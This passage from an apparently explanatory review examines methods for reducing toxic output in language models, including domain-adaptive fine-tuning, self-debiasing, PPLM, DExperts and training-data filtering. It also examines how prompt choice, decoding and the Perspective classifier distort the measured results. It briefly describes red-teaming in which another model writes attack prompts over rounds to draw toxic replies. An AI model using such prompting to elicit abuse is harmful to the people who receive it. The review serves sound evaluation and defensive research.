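Some prompts are probably in the subset by luck because of how the researchers chose it. If each of the five models has a 10% chance per try of scoring 0.9 or more on a prompt, the prompt enters the subset 69% of the time. With a 2% chance per try, it enters about 1% of the time (calculated by treating tries as independent). There are so many mildly risky prompts that a few hundred of the 1,225 could be ordinary ones that happened to get a high-scoring output from every model. Rerunning the subset would therefore probably give somewhat lower scores than the selection suggests, even with the same models.

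At least 10% of the 1,225 came from unreliable news sites or from forums that Reddit had banned or restricted. That share isn't obviously unusual, since at least 12% of the documents that have a reliability rating and appear in both OpenWebText and GPT-2's training data come from news sites of low or mixed reliability.

The copy of the dataset distributed with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has 99,442 prompts, each labeled as "challenging" or not. Later researchers used the challenging prompts as a harder test of methods that had looked good on other tests.

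### A model in Wikipedia mode

Before treating any model, the researchers ran the full set of prompts through five models, including GPT-1, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-2, and CTRL. Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce Research introduced CTRL in *CTRL* (2019) and designed it to let users choose the style of the output.

| Model | Training text | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
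| GPT-1 | About 7,000 books | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages linked from Reddit | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | Web crawl, linked web pages, books, Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL, web mode | 140 GB from many sources | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia mode | The same 140 GB | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The last row surprised Gehman and colleagues. They wrote that the model in Wikipedia mode had similar toxicity to the others "even though it was trained on just Wikipedia", and took this as a sign that the prompt can matter more than where the training data came from.

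But there is no Wikipedia-only model. Two other passages of the same paper describe the setup correctly, as a single CTRL model with a different code in front of the text. Keskar and colleagues trained one network of 1.63 billion weights on Wikipedia in four languages, posts from 45 Reddit forums, Amazon reviews, news, books and a version of OpenWebText. Each training sequence began with a code naming its source, so the model learned the probability of a text $x$ given a code $c$:

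$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Putting the Wikipedia code first makes encyclopedic text more likely, but it doesn't change the model's weights, which still contain everything the model learned from Reddit. *BOLD* (2021), a later study of bias in generated text, likewise describes the mode as one of three codes used with one model.

So the comparison can show how much one code at the start of a text restrains a model trained on plenty of abuse, but not how a model trained only on an encyclopedia would behave. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia mode was clearly less toxic than the other models. After a toxic half-sentence, it differed from the web mode by only 0.03, probably because every toxic word in the prompt is evidence against the Wikipedia code. The attribute markers added to GPT-2 worked much the same way, and they also failed on toxic prompts.

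Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested whether training data matter by training 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, removing some of the text before each run. Books and general web pages contributed most to toxic output. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reached a compatible result with a much smaller model trained on eight collections of text. A web crawl and BookCorpus had the most influence on how the model handled ToxiGen, a set of machine-written abuse aimed at minority groups.

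GPT-1 was trained only on books, from a collection called BookCorpus. Gehman and colleagues scored 100,000 BookCorpus sentences and found that 9.1% were toxic, which makes GPT-1's first place in the table less surprising. The origin of the data seems to matter after all, at least when comparing models trained on different data.

### Had the model memorised the abuse?

Gehman and colleagues asked whether a language model can ever fully forget the toxic text in its training data. They suggested two possible reasons why some toxicity remained after DAPT, but tested neither. The model might have memorised toxic passages, or toxic examples might stand out more in training and so be harder to unlearn.

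Memorisation in the strict sense means that the model reproduces passages from its training data. It could have happened here, because at least 2.3 million of GPT-2's training documents, about 29%, also appear in OpenWebText, where the prompts came from. GPT-2's training data therefore probably included some of the test sentences in full. The researchers had the real ending of every sentence and could easily have counted how often the model reproduced it, but they don't report doing so.

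The five-model table counts against this explanation. GPT-1 was the most toxic model on both kinds of prompt, although it was trained on no web pages. CTRL was less toxic, even though its training data included a version of OpenWebText. If the models were reproducing particular sentences from their training data, CTRL should have been the more toxic of the two. The models probably share a general knowledge of how insults work in English, which a model can learn from novels.

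The idea that abuse is especially hard to unlearn is harder to dismiss. Training on toxic text offers a rough comparison with training on clean text, because both used the same number of documents and passes. With no prompt, clean training cut the chance that a single output was toxic from 1.6% to 0.4%, a factor of about four. Toxic training raised it to 10%, a factor of about six. Abuse therefore looks somewhat easier to teach than to remove. But about 96% of GPT-2's original training data was already non-toxic by Perspective's scores, so the clean documents added little new, while the toxic ones were very different from most of that data. This difference alone could explain the imbalance.

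A more mundane explanation, raised earlier, is that clean documents rarely contain the kinds of context that abuse follows. This fits the finding that clean training helped less when the model was given a prompt. It fits less well with the rough rates per try, where clean training helped about as much on toxic prompts as on non-toxic ones.

Copying from the prompt explains only a little of GPT-2's swearing. GPT-2 swore more after prompts with more swearing, but the correlation was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation (0.17 squared).

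Later experiments on larger models give the unlearning idea some support:

| Model | Non-toxic prompts, before and after DAPT | Toxic prompts, before and after DAPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | 0.48 to 0.23 (−52%) | 0.88 to 0.59 (−33%) |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million weights | 0.52 to 0.36 (−31%) | not tested |
| 1.3 billion weights | 0.51 to 0.33 (−35%) | 0.90 to 0.79 (−12%) |

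The middle row comes from Liu and colleagues and the last from Wang and colleagues. The percentages are calculated from the table's other figures. The models start out about equally toxic, but the same kind of training on clean text reduces toxicity less in the two larger ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models need more effort, such as more clean text, to unlearn toxicity from pretraining.

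This may be because larger networks store more of the abuse they read, or because a fixed amount of extra training changes a large network less, whatever the subject. The 1.3-billion-parameter model also had different pretraining data, and Google updates Perspective from time to time, so small differences between the rows mean little.

A more direct test would measure how well the fine-tuned model still predicts toxic text written by people. If DAPT had made the model forget toxic language, its loss on such text should rise much more than its loss on clean text. Gehman and colleagues set aside 1,535 highly toxic documents for evaluation, but they published perplexities only for general web text and its non-toxic part.

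If toxicity is hard to remove after pretraining, it should help to address it during pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) tried this by labelling toxic and acceptable text in the pretraining data, much as the 2020 study had done with attribute markers at the end of training. Another language model then wrote attack prompts over ten rounds, keeping what worked. Replies from the model trained with labels were up to ten times less toxic than those from a model with ordinary pretraining, and it also held up well on challenging prompts from the 2020 set. In the 2020 study, adding markers late had only reduced GPT-2's toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.88 to 0.84.

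This is the best evidence here that the timing of the signal matters, but it isn't conclusive. The pretrained model saw labels throughout its training, while GPT-2 saw them on about 150,000 documents, so the amount of labelled text could explain the difference just as well. Even with early labels, the model's toxicity scores kept rising with each round of attack prompts and showed no clear plateau after ten.

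## 2021–2022: how the choice of prompts changed the verdict

Gehman and colleagues released their prompts with a toxicity score for each, so later groups could test on any part of the set. In 2021 and 2022, researchers tested detoxified models on the challenging subset, on the 5,000 most toxic prompts and on 10,000 non-toxic ones, and some also reused the 2019 triggers. The same method could look excellent on one of these tests and nearly useless on another, and results could differ even when the prompts were the same.

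### Opposite rankings on the same prompts

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested DAPT on the challenging subset, the 1,225 prompts that had drawn highly toxic text from all five untreated models in 2020. They compared it with a word filter and with their own decoding-time method, self-debiasing, which needs no training text. Self-debiasing runs the model on the prompt $x$ and again on the same prompt with a line in front announcing that the text contains, for example, rude or disrespectful language. Words that become more probable after the announcement are likely to be the unwanted ones, so the method lowers their probability:

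$$\Delta(w) = P(w \mid x) - P(w \mid \text{announcement}, x)$$

$$\tilde{P}(w \mid x) \propto P(w \mid x)\, e^{\lambda \min(\Delta(w),\, 0)}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly words are suppressed. At $\lambda = 100$, a word whose probability rises from 5% to 8% after the announcement loses 95% of its weight (calculated).

Schick and colleagues ask a model for toxic text in order to avoid it. They explain that language models handled negation badly, and that a line promising a text is not racist usually comes before text that has something to do with racism. This agrees with the experiment in which a promise of no rude language made a model ruder.

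On GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, DAPT lowered the share of toxic continuations from 61.1% to 51.5%. The word filter lowered it to 44.5%, and self-debiasing at its strongest setting lowered it to 29.5%.

Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, found the opposite ranking with the smallest GPT-2. DAPT cut toxic continuations from 38.9% to 16.5%, or to 11.2% with more training text, while self-debiasing only cut them to 31.7%.

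| | Schick and colleagues | Park and Rudzicz |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | GPT-2 small, 124 million weights |
| Clean text for DAPT | 10,000 documents | 290 MB or 722 MB |
| Filter on that text | Below 0.25 on six Perspective scores | Least toxic 2% or 5% of documents |
| How the model chose words | Beam search | Not stated |
| Toxic, untreated | 61.1% | 38.9% |
| Toxic, DAPT | 51.5% | 16.5% or 11.2% |
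| Toxic, word filter | 44.5% | Not tested |
| Toxic, self-debiasing | 29.5% | 31.7% |

These figures are much lower than the probability of toxic output over 25 tries would be. Schick and colleagues generated one continuation per prompt. Park and Rudzicz don't give a number, but nearly all their two-decimal percentages match whole-number counts out of 1,199 (own calculation), so they probably also generated one per prompt and lost a few prompts. Over 25 tries, the untreated models would score close to 100%, because the prompts were selected for the subset on that basis. Even the best DAPT model here, at 11.2% per try, would produce toxic text at least once in 25 tries on 95% of prompts if all prompts were equally risky (own calculation). The real figure would be lower, because some prompts are much riskier than others.

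### What could explain the reversal

The untreated models already differ by 22 points. Size is an unlikely reason, since it made almost no difference to the untreated models that Wang and colleagues tested. Beam search is a more likely one. It keeps the few most probable sequences at every step (three here) and outputs the highest-scoring one at the end, without random sampling. Xu and colleagues found that beam search makes text much more toxic when the prompts are toxic, especially when it keeps more sequences. After a toxic prompt, toxic words are among the most probable, so beam search favors them.

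Beam search may also hide the effect of DAPT. Suppose the most probable continuation of a prompt is toxic, with a 40% chance, and the most probable clean one has a 10% chance. If fine-tuning halves the toxic continuation's chance to 20% and the others gain in proportion, the clean one rises to about 13%. The toxic continuation would then appear half as often with random sampling, but beam search would still produce it every time. A word filter sets the probability of a swearword to zero, and strong self-debiasing comes close to that, so with either method the toxic continuation may no longer be the most probable. This would explain the order that Schick and colleagues found, but they didn't run DAPT with random sampling, so it is only a guess.

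The studies also used very different amounts of clean text. Liu and colleagues put the usual DAPT corpus of about 150,000 documents at 63 million tokens, or roughly 290 MB, which is the size of Park and Rudzicz's smaller corpus. Schick and colleagues used 10,000 documents, about a fifteenth as much text if the documents were of similar length. They made three passes in batches of 512, which works out to only about 60 updates for GPT-2 XL if each document counted as one training example. The same schedule with 150,000 documents would give nearly 900.

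Their text was also less clean. OpenWebText documents have an average toxicity score of about 0.16, so a cutoff of 0.25 lets through many ordinary pages. Park and Rudzicz's two corpora averaged 0.014 and 0.024. The larger one worked better despite being slightly more toxic, so once text is this clean, adding more seems to matter more than cleaning it further.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on even cleaner text, generated from a single very clean prompt and with an average toxicity score of 0.0004. The model still wrote toxic text at least once in 25 tries for 83% of toxic prompts, compared with 79% after ordinary DAPT. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the training text.

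Model size probably explains only a little of DAPT's weak showing. When Wang and colleagues applied the same DAPT treatment to models of different sizes, it cut toxicity on toxic prompts by about 39% in the 126-million-weight model and 31% in the 1.3-billion one (calculated with the earlier formula for the rate per try). The two studies on the challenging subset differ far more, with cuts of 16% for GPT-2 XL and 58% to 71% for GPT-2 small. DAPT also beat the word filter in the 1.3-billion model, which is almost as large as GPT-2 XL, when it used 150,000 documents and random sampling. The training text or the decoding is therefore a more likely cause than size, and rerunning the 2021 experiment with the full 150,000 documents would show which.

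Size matters more for self-debiasing, which depends on the model's ability to recognise toxic text. Schick and colleagues tested this by showing models 20,000 generated texts for each of six kinds of abuse and asking whether the text contained it. GPT-2 XL was right 72.7% of the time on average, while the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any of the six. Announcing that rude text will follow can't do much to a model that doesn't distinguish rude text from polite text. This is probably why self-debiasing cut toxicity by 52% in GPT-2 XL but 19% in GPT-2 small. Smaller models recognised toxicity somewhat better when it was described differently, so a better announcement might have helped.

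DAPT probably did badly in the 2021 study because it had too little text and an unfavourable decoder. Self-debiasing probably did badly in the 2022 study because its model was too small. Both results are correct, but neither gives a general ranking of the methods.

The ranking of detoxification methods has continued to depend on the model being detoxified. *UniDetox* (2025) fine-tuned three newer models, each with about seven billion weights, on detoxifying text distilled from GPT-2 XL. Its results varied less from model to model than those of rival methods, including DExperts, Liu and colleagues' method of steering a model with two auxiliary models.

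Park and Rudzicz also reversed a second result. Liu and colleagues had found that steering away from a model trained on toxic comments reduced toxicity much more than DAPT did. When Park and Rudzicz steered away from a copy of GPT-2 trained on toxic web pages, toxic continuations fell only from 38.9% to 29.5%, a much smaller reduction than DAPT achieved. But the two studies used different steering rules. Park and Rudzicz reused the self-debiasing formula, which depends on the difference between two probabilities, while Liu and colleagues' rule depends on the ratio. If the toxic copy raises a rare word's probability from 0.01% to 0.11%, the difference rule at $\lambda = 100$ removes about 10% of the word's weight, while the ratio rule at Liu and colleagues' setting removes more than 99% (arithmetic). For a common word that goes from 5% to 8%, the difference rule removes more. Which rule looks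 better could thus depend on whether the test prompts make toxic words common or rare.

Toxic text did help when Park and Rudzicz combined it with clean training. They applied DAPT on the cleanest 5% of documents and steered the model away from the toxic copy, which reduced toxic continuations to 5.75%, the lowest rate in either study.

### PPLM on triggers and on natural prompts

PPLM's results show how much the type of prompt can matter. Dathathri and colleagues had reported that it cut the share of toxic passages on ten optimised triggers from 63.6% to 4.6%. Xu and colleagues then ran it with the large GPT-2 on the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which were written by people, and the average toxicity score fell only from 49.2 to 46.0 out of 100.

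The two figures use different metrics, but that can't explain most of the gap between them. The trigger result is the share of passages that human raters labeled toxic, and the result on natural prompts is an average of classifier scores. The average could stay high while the share of toxic texts fell sharply, but only if almost every harmless text scored just under the threshold. If only 4.6% of the continuations had scored 0.5 or more, the other 95.4% would need an average of at least 0.43 to bring the overall mean to 0.46 (calculated). The non-toxic documents that Wang and colleagues' models wrote averaged around 0.11, and although text after a toxic prompt will score higher than that, an average of 0.43 is hard to believe.

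The two studies also used different models. Dathathri and colleagues used the medium GPT-2, while Liu and colleagues tested PPLM on the large one and found that it barely reduced toxicity on non-toxic prompts either. PPLM might therefore work worse on the large model, whatever the prompts. Separating the two explanations would require running the medium model on the toxic prompts or the large one on the triggers.

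A 3.2-point improvement is also not much larger than the effect of an ordinary decoding setting. When Xu and colleagues let the untreated model draw from its 40 most probable tokens instead of 10, its average on the toxic prompts fell by 2.2 points. They report that on prompts for writing stories, drawing from more tokens made the text more toxic. Toxic words are unlikely after an ordinary opening, so limiting the model to its most probable tokens removes them, but they are likely after a toxic opening, where the same limit makes them more frequent.

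Xu and colleagues' own method, which favours tokens to which a toxic copy of GPT-2 assigns low probability, lowered the average on the toxic prompts to 26.1. It had only tied with PPLM on the triggers, so testing on triggers alone would have missed the 20-point gap between the two methods on natural prompts. Both methods had cut the rate on the triggers to about that for a bare group name, which left little room for a difference.

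### Training a model on its own clean text

Wang and colleagues kept the scorer, the number of tries and the sampling fixed, and reported results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. Their study is therefore the cleanest evidence that the mix of prompts can change which method performs best.

The researchers fine-tuned models on text that the same models had written, which they generated in three ways. In the first, the model wrote without a prompt. In the second, it followed a handwritten opening line that described the text as kind and respectful, repeated and phrased as a question. In the third, it continued the first halves of its own least toxic documents. Each method left 50,000 documents after filtering, a third as many as DAPT used. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 tries for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

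| Treatment | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 51% | 59% |
| Word filter | 86% | 47% | 56% |
| DAPT | 79% | 33% | 43% |
| Own text, handwritten opening | 85% | 31% | 43% |
| Own text, no prompt | 75% | 28% | 38% |
| Own text, clean openings | 77% | 26% | 37% |
| DExperts | 47% | 11% | 18% |
| Own text (clean openings) and DExperts | 40% | 7% | 14% |

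On all prompts together, DAPT and the handwritten opening tie at 43%, but DAPT is six points better on toxic prompts and two points worse on non-toxic ones. They tie because about 22% of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are toxic. These gaps imply that DAPT would do better overall if more than a quarter of the prompts were toxic, and the handwritten opening would do better if fewer were. The 22% is a by-product of how Gehman and colleagues sampled their sentences.

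The ranking of the best two versions of self-generated text also depends on the prompts. The version with clean openings does better on non-toxic prompts and worse on toxic ones, by two points in each case. These are single training runs, so I wouldn't put much weight on gaps that small.

Self-generated text beat DAPT at every size they tried, and human raters saw the same broad pattern. But its lead was much wider on non-toxic prompts:

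| Weights | Toxic prompts: untreated, DAPT, own text | Non-toxic prompts: untreated, DAPT, own text |
|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 88%, 72%, 69% | 48%, 28%, 19% |
| 357 million | 90%, 78%, 77% | 49%, 33%, 24% |
| 1.3 billion | 90%, 79%, 77% | 51%, 33%, 26% |
| 8.3 billion | 89%, 79%, 76% | 50%, 35%, 28% |
| 530 billion | 88%, 82%, 80% | 51%, 39%, 32% |

Training on the model's own text instead of curated web pages (DAPT) reduces toxic output by seven to nine points on non-toxic prompts but only one to three on toxic ones. The ceiling effect that also distorted the 2020 results explains part of this gap, but some of it remains after a correction. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the rate of toxic output per try with self-generated text is about 25% below DAPT's on non-toxic prompts and only 6% below it on toxic prompts (calculated by treating prompts as equally risky).

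Wang and colleagues argue that self-generated text covers what the model is likely to write and also avoids a mismatch in ordinary training, where the model is trained on human text but later has to continue its own. If they are right, it makes sense that the advantage of self-generated text shrinks after a toxic prompt. A model that writes freely rarely produces abuse, and the filter removes most of the abuse it does produce, so the training text hardly ever includes a polite continuation of an abusive sentence.

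The largest model was the hardest to change. Untreated, it scored 88% on toxic prompts. Doubling its self-generated text to 100,000 documents lowered its score from 80% to 78%. Training for five passes instead of three brought it only to 76%, and average accuracy on nine standard language tasks fell from 62.6% to 58.8%. Someone who looked only at this model and toxic prompts would probably conclude that fine-tuning on clean text barely works, but the smallest model's toxicity on non-toxic prompts fell by more than half.

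### Ten thousand non-toxic prompts

Liu and colleagues began the practice of testing on a random 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts, because they were interested in users who give a model an ordinary sentence and unexpectedly get abuse back. This is a reasonable choice, and it also takes a tenth as many generations as testing on the full set.

On this test, DExperts had a toxicity probability of about 0.13, much lower than DAPT's 0.36. Another decoding-time method, from *GeDi* (2020), uses a small second model to estimate how toxic each possible next word would make the text. It scored 0.22.

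In Wang and colleagues' table above, DExperts scored 11% on non-toxic prompts, close to the original result, and 47% on toxic ones. It still did far better than every fine-tuned model on toxic prompts, so the convention of testing on non-toxic prompts had not misidentified the better method. But it had made the remaining problem look about four times smaller than it is for a user who starts with something abusive.

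The choice of quality measure also changed the verdict. Liu and colleagues used a larger GPT-2 to measure how predictable the generated text was, and found that DExperts reduced fluency about as much as DAPT did. Wang and colleagues tested the model steered by DExperts and found that its perplexity on held-out text nearly doubled, from 10.2 to 19.9. Its accuracy on the nine tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.2%, slightly below that of an untreated model with a tenth of the weights. DAPT caused no loss of accuracy. A developer who needs a working model might well prefer DAPT despite its higher toxicity.

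The non-toxic prompts are a poor sample of ordinary use, and they aren't a stress test because few of them are challenging. A random 10,000 of them would include about 160 challenging prompts (calculated) if every challenging prompt were non-toxic. Many are toxic, so the true number is smaller.

*GeDi* aimed for prompts between these extremes. It took comments that people had labeled toxic, cut them off after at least 30 characters, and kept the openings that a classifier was less sure were toxic. These were the beginnings of hostile comments, mostly without the explicit abuse. They are closer to what a moderately ill-tempered user would type than either extreme is, but some will have passed only because the classifier missed an insult, so its errors affect the test.

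### Selection, averages and zero counts

Some problems come with the design of these tests and would remain with a perfect scorer.

Choosing prompts because they made an untreated model write toxic text favours any other model later tested on them. Suppose two models are equally toxic. Each writes abuse on 10% of all prompts, and half of the prompts that make one write abuse also make the other do so. An experimenter runs model A, keeps the prompts on which it wrote abuse, and tests both models on those. A scores 100% and B scores 50%. If B were a fine-tuned version of A, fine-tuning would appear to have halved toxicity.

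Gehman and colleagues selected the challenging subset using five untreated models. One of them was GPT-2 small, which Park and Rudzicz fine-tuned, so some of their improvement may be an artefact of the selection. Schick and colleagues' comparison is less exposed to this problem because it used GPT-2 XL, which was not among the five.

The selection effect is probably modest here. Gehman and colleagues kept only prompts that led all five models to write toxic text, and a prompt that does this will usually do the same with a sixth. The untreated GPT-2 small also wrote toxic text on 38.9% of the subset, apparently in a single try, compared with roughly 8% per try on toxic prompts in general, so most of these prompts really are hard. Selection alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from 38.9% to 11.2%. Neither group ran the control that would settle this, which is to fine-tune the same model on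 an equal amount of unfiltered web text and test it on the same prompts.

Averages are a separate problem. Expected maximum toxicity sounds like a worst case, but it is still an average over prompts. If $q_i$ is the toxic rate on prompt $i$ and $\bar{q}$ is the average rate over $N$ prompts, the rate on the worst prompt can lie anywhere in this range:

$$\bar{q} \;\le\; \max_i q_i \;\le\; \min(1,\, N\bar{q})$$

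An average rate of one in ten thousand across 10,000 prompts could mean that one prompt produces abuse every time. Toxicity probability has the same weakness. A score of 12% could mean that every prompt carries a 0.5% risk per try, or that 12% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. The second model is much more useful to an attacker, who only has to find one bad prompt and can then reuse it. Publishing the scores for individual prompts, or at least the highest few, would show which kind of model was tested.

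Finally, a method might score zero. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent draws, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ of them is $(1-p)^N$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of giving a clean result is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

A model that produced no toxic output on the 1,225 challenging prompts could still have a failure rate of about 0.24%, and one that produced none on 10,000 prompts could have a rate of 0.03%. At 0.03%, a service that answers a million such prompts a day could produce 300 toxic replies daily. Drawing 25 continuations for each of the 10,000 prompts doesn't give 250,000 independent tests, because continuations of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the extra continuations add no information.

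The bound on the failure rate holds only for prompts drawn at random from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover an attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random. Ten thousand clean results on non-toxic web sentences put no limit on the failure rate for toxic sentences or optimised strings.

Park and Rudzicz's combined method did bring the rate of toxic text to 0.00% for four of the eight groups they tested on BOLD, a set of prompts for measuring bias that is much milder than the challenging subset. They don't give the number of prompts per group, but the percentages fit 103 prompts for each ethnic group and 59 for each side of politics (own calculation). Zero in 103 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%, and zero in 59 with up to 5%. For prompts about Asian people, the untreated model had scored 1.94%, or two toxic texts out of 103, so the drop to zero is too small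 to establish that the method had any effect on that group.

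## 2021–2025: how far the toxicity scores can be trusted

Perspective produced almost all the scores in the experiments so far, and it was often used to select text clean enough for training. If its scores are wrong, the conclusions about detoxified models may be wrong too. Researchers checked it by asking people to rate the same texts and by running old texts through newer versions of the classifier.

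### Filtering before and after training

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion weights at DeepMind on C4, a large collection of web pages. They tried three treatments, alone and combined:

- Training filter. They removed every C4 document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, and one of 0.05 kept only 22%.
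- Output filter. For each continuation, the program drew up to four candidates and returned the first one that a second toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the lowest-scoring one. They trained this second classifier themselves, so that Perspective would not both filter the output and grade it.
- PPLM, the decoding-time method from 2019.

The table gives toxicity probability over 25 continuations.

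| Treatment | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

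PPLM's 0.76 on toxic prompts is within the range of 0.49 to 0.81 calculated earlier for PPLM on GPT-2 with 25 tries, though the underlying model here is different.

The output filter failed far more often than it would have under two simple assumptions. If all toxic prompts were equally risky, the untreated model wrote toxic text on about 7.8% of tries. If the two classifiers also agreed, the filter would fail only when all four candidates were toxic, and about 0.1% of prompts would draw toxic text at least once in 25 tries (calculated). The real figure was 31%, so some prompts must draw toxic text nearly every time, or the classifiers must disagree about what is toxic, and probably both are true.

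### What the filtered model still did

Filtering the training data is a stronger treatment than DAPT, because a model trained only on filtered text has no earlier training on flagged pages to undo. The model trained on documents with toxicity scores of 0.05 or less still wrote toxic text at least once for 41% of toxic prompts.

By the earlier formula, the filter cut the toxic rate per try on toxic prompts by 73%, from 7.8% to 2.1%. It cut the rate by 77% with no prompt and by 68% on non-toxic prompts, so the benefit shrank little as the prompts got harder. DAPT's cuts in 2020, on a smaller model, had shrunk from 76% to 57%.

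Such a model could still learn abuse, because a long page can have a low overall score and contain a few nasty sentences. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, which its documentation didn't mention. Unless researchers split their documents first, a filter would have missed anything after that point. The same applies to the clean text for DAPT.

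Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the treated model predicts toxic text written by people, which the 2020 study had not done. On documents scoring below 0.1 for toxicity, the strictest filter raised the loss per token from 2.30 to 2.47. On documents scoring 0.5 or more, it raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.52. The model had become much worse at predicting toxic text in particular, but it still did far better than a model that guessed evenly among the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which would have a loss of about 10.4 (calculated).

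The filtered model also still represented the difference between toxic and clean text. PPLM's classifier, which reads the network's internal values, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.78 on the untreated model and 0.73 on the filtered one. Filtering out nearly four-fifths of the training documents did little to remove this distinction, so a few passes of fine-tuning on clean text are unlikely to do more.

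### What the human raters found

For each model, Welbl and colleagues had at least three people judge whether each of 300 continuations added to the toxicity already in the prompt. Because detoxified models rarely produce high-scoring text, the researchers included more of it in the sample and corrected for this in the averages.

Models with lower Perspective scores almost always got lower average toxicity ratings from people too. Stronger treatment therefore did produce less offensive text.

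Among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, the average score stayed around 0.85 for every model, but the average human rating fell to near zero as the treatments got stronger. Most of the texts that still scored high after strong treatment were false alarms. Welbl and colleagues wrote that the automatic metrics may have reached a point of exhaustion.

Many of the false alarms involved the names of groups. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Dialect had a similar effect. When prompted with tweets in African-American English, the filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for tweets in white-aligned English. But human raters gave the two sets of texts average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference within the margin of error for 100 texts each.

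These errors also affect training, because a filter that wrongly flags text about a group removes that text from the corpus. The filtered models lost more ability to predict African-American English than white-aligned English, and more ability to predict text about actresses than text about male actors.

Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Agreement between raters was 0.49 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Raters often disagreed about sarcasm, news-style reports of violence, and quotations of abuse.

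### Why agreement falls when toxicity is low

Suppose a share $\pi$ of a model's continuations is toxic in the eyes of people. The classifier flags a share $s$ of the toxic texts and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The measured toxicity rate $m$ and the share of flagged texts that are really toxic are then

$$m = \pi s + (1-\pi) f, \qquad P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

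Take a classifier that catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. These values are made up for illustration.

| Texts that are really toxic | Texts flagged | Flagged texts that are really toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.9% | 93% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 14% |

Every row uses the same classifier. As the model improves, true detections disappear but false alarms remain, so the measured rate can't fall much below 0.5%. Taking the worst of 25 continuations increases the error, so a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of about 12% with this classifier (calculated).

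The output filter also makes Perspective's scores less reliable. It removes the texts that its own classifier labels toxic, so the texts that Perspective still flags are mostly those on which the two classifiers disagree, and many of these are Perspective's mistakes. The 20-token limit on continuations also causes errors, because it can cut a harmless word down to one that looks like an obscenity.

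Perspective's high scores may also overstate how likely a text is to be toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, as saying that it adjusted the scores on a set of comments in which half were toxic. If so, a score of 0.85 is much weaker evidence of toxicity for a model that is rarely toxic. If only 1% of a model's texts were toxic, a text with that score would have about a 5% chance of being toxic (own calculation). That estimate is probably too low, because Welbl and colleagues found good agreement for their untreated model, which was also rarely toxic.

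### Uncertain levels, clearer direction

Schick and colleagues had people check self-debiasing, their decoding-time method, on 100 of the challenging prompts. Perspective rated 69% of GPT-2 XL's continuations toxic, but the human raters rated only 39% toxic. Self-debiasing cut both figures by roughly half. We therefore don't know how toxic GPT-2 XL was on these prompts, but self-debiasing clearly made it less toxic.

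The formula above explains why a flawed classifier can get the direction right. If $s$ and $f$ stay the same before and after treatment, then

$$m_{\text{before}} - m_{\text{after}} = (\pi_{\text{before}} - \pi_{\text{after}})(s - f)$$

As long as the classifier flags toxic texts more often than harmless ones, the measured rate falls whenever the true rate does, but the measured drop can still be too large or too small.

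In this study, $f$ fell. Before self-debiasing, Perspective must have flagged at least 49% of the texts that the raters considered harmless (30 of 61), even if it caught every toxic one. Had that share stayed at 49%, Perspective's figure would have fallen only to about 59%, instead of roughly halving. Self-debiasing probably also removed borderline text that Perspective flags and people tolerate. The change in $f$ favoured the treatment here, whereas false alarms made the remaining toxicity of Welbl and colleagues' strongly filtered models look worse than it was.

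A third human check shows how much the worst-of-25 measure magnifies differences. Liu and colleagues showed raters pairs of single continuations, one from GPT-2 and one from their steering method, DExperts. Raters judged the DExperts text less toxic only 10% more often than the reverse, although toxicity probability over 25 tries had fallen from 0.520 to 0.128. The two results are compatible because GPT-2 wrote toxic text on about 2.9% of single tries and DExperts on about 0.5% (calculated as before), so neither text was toxic in most pairs.

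### Perspective changes over time

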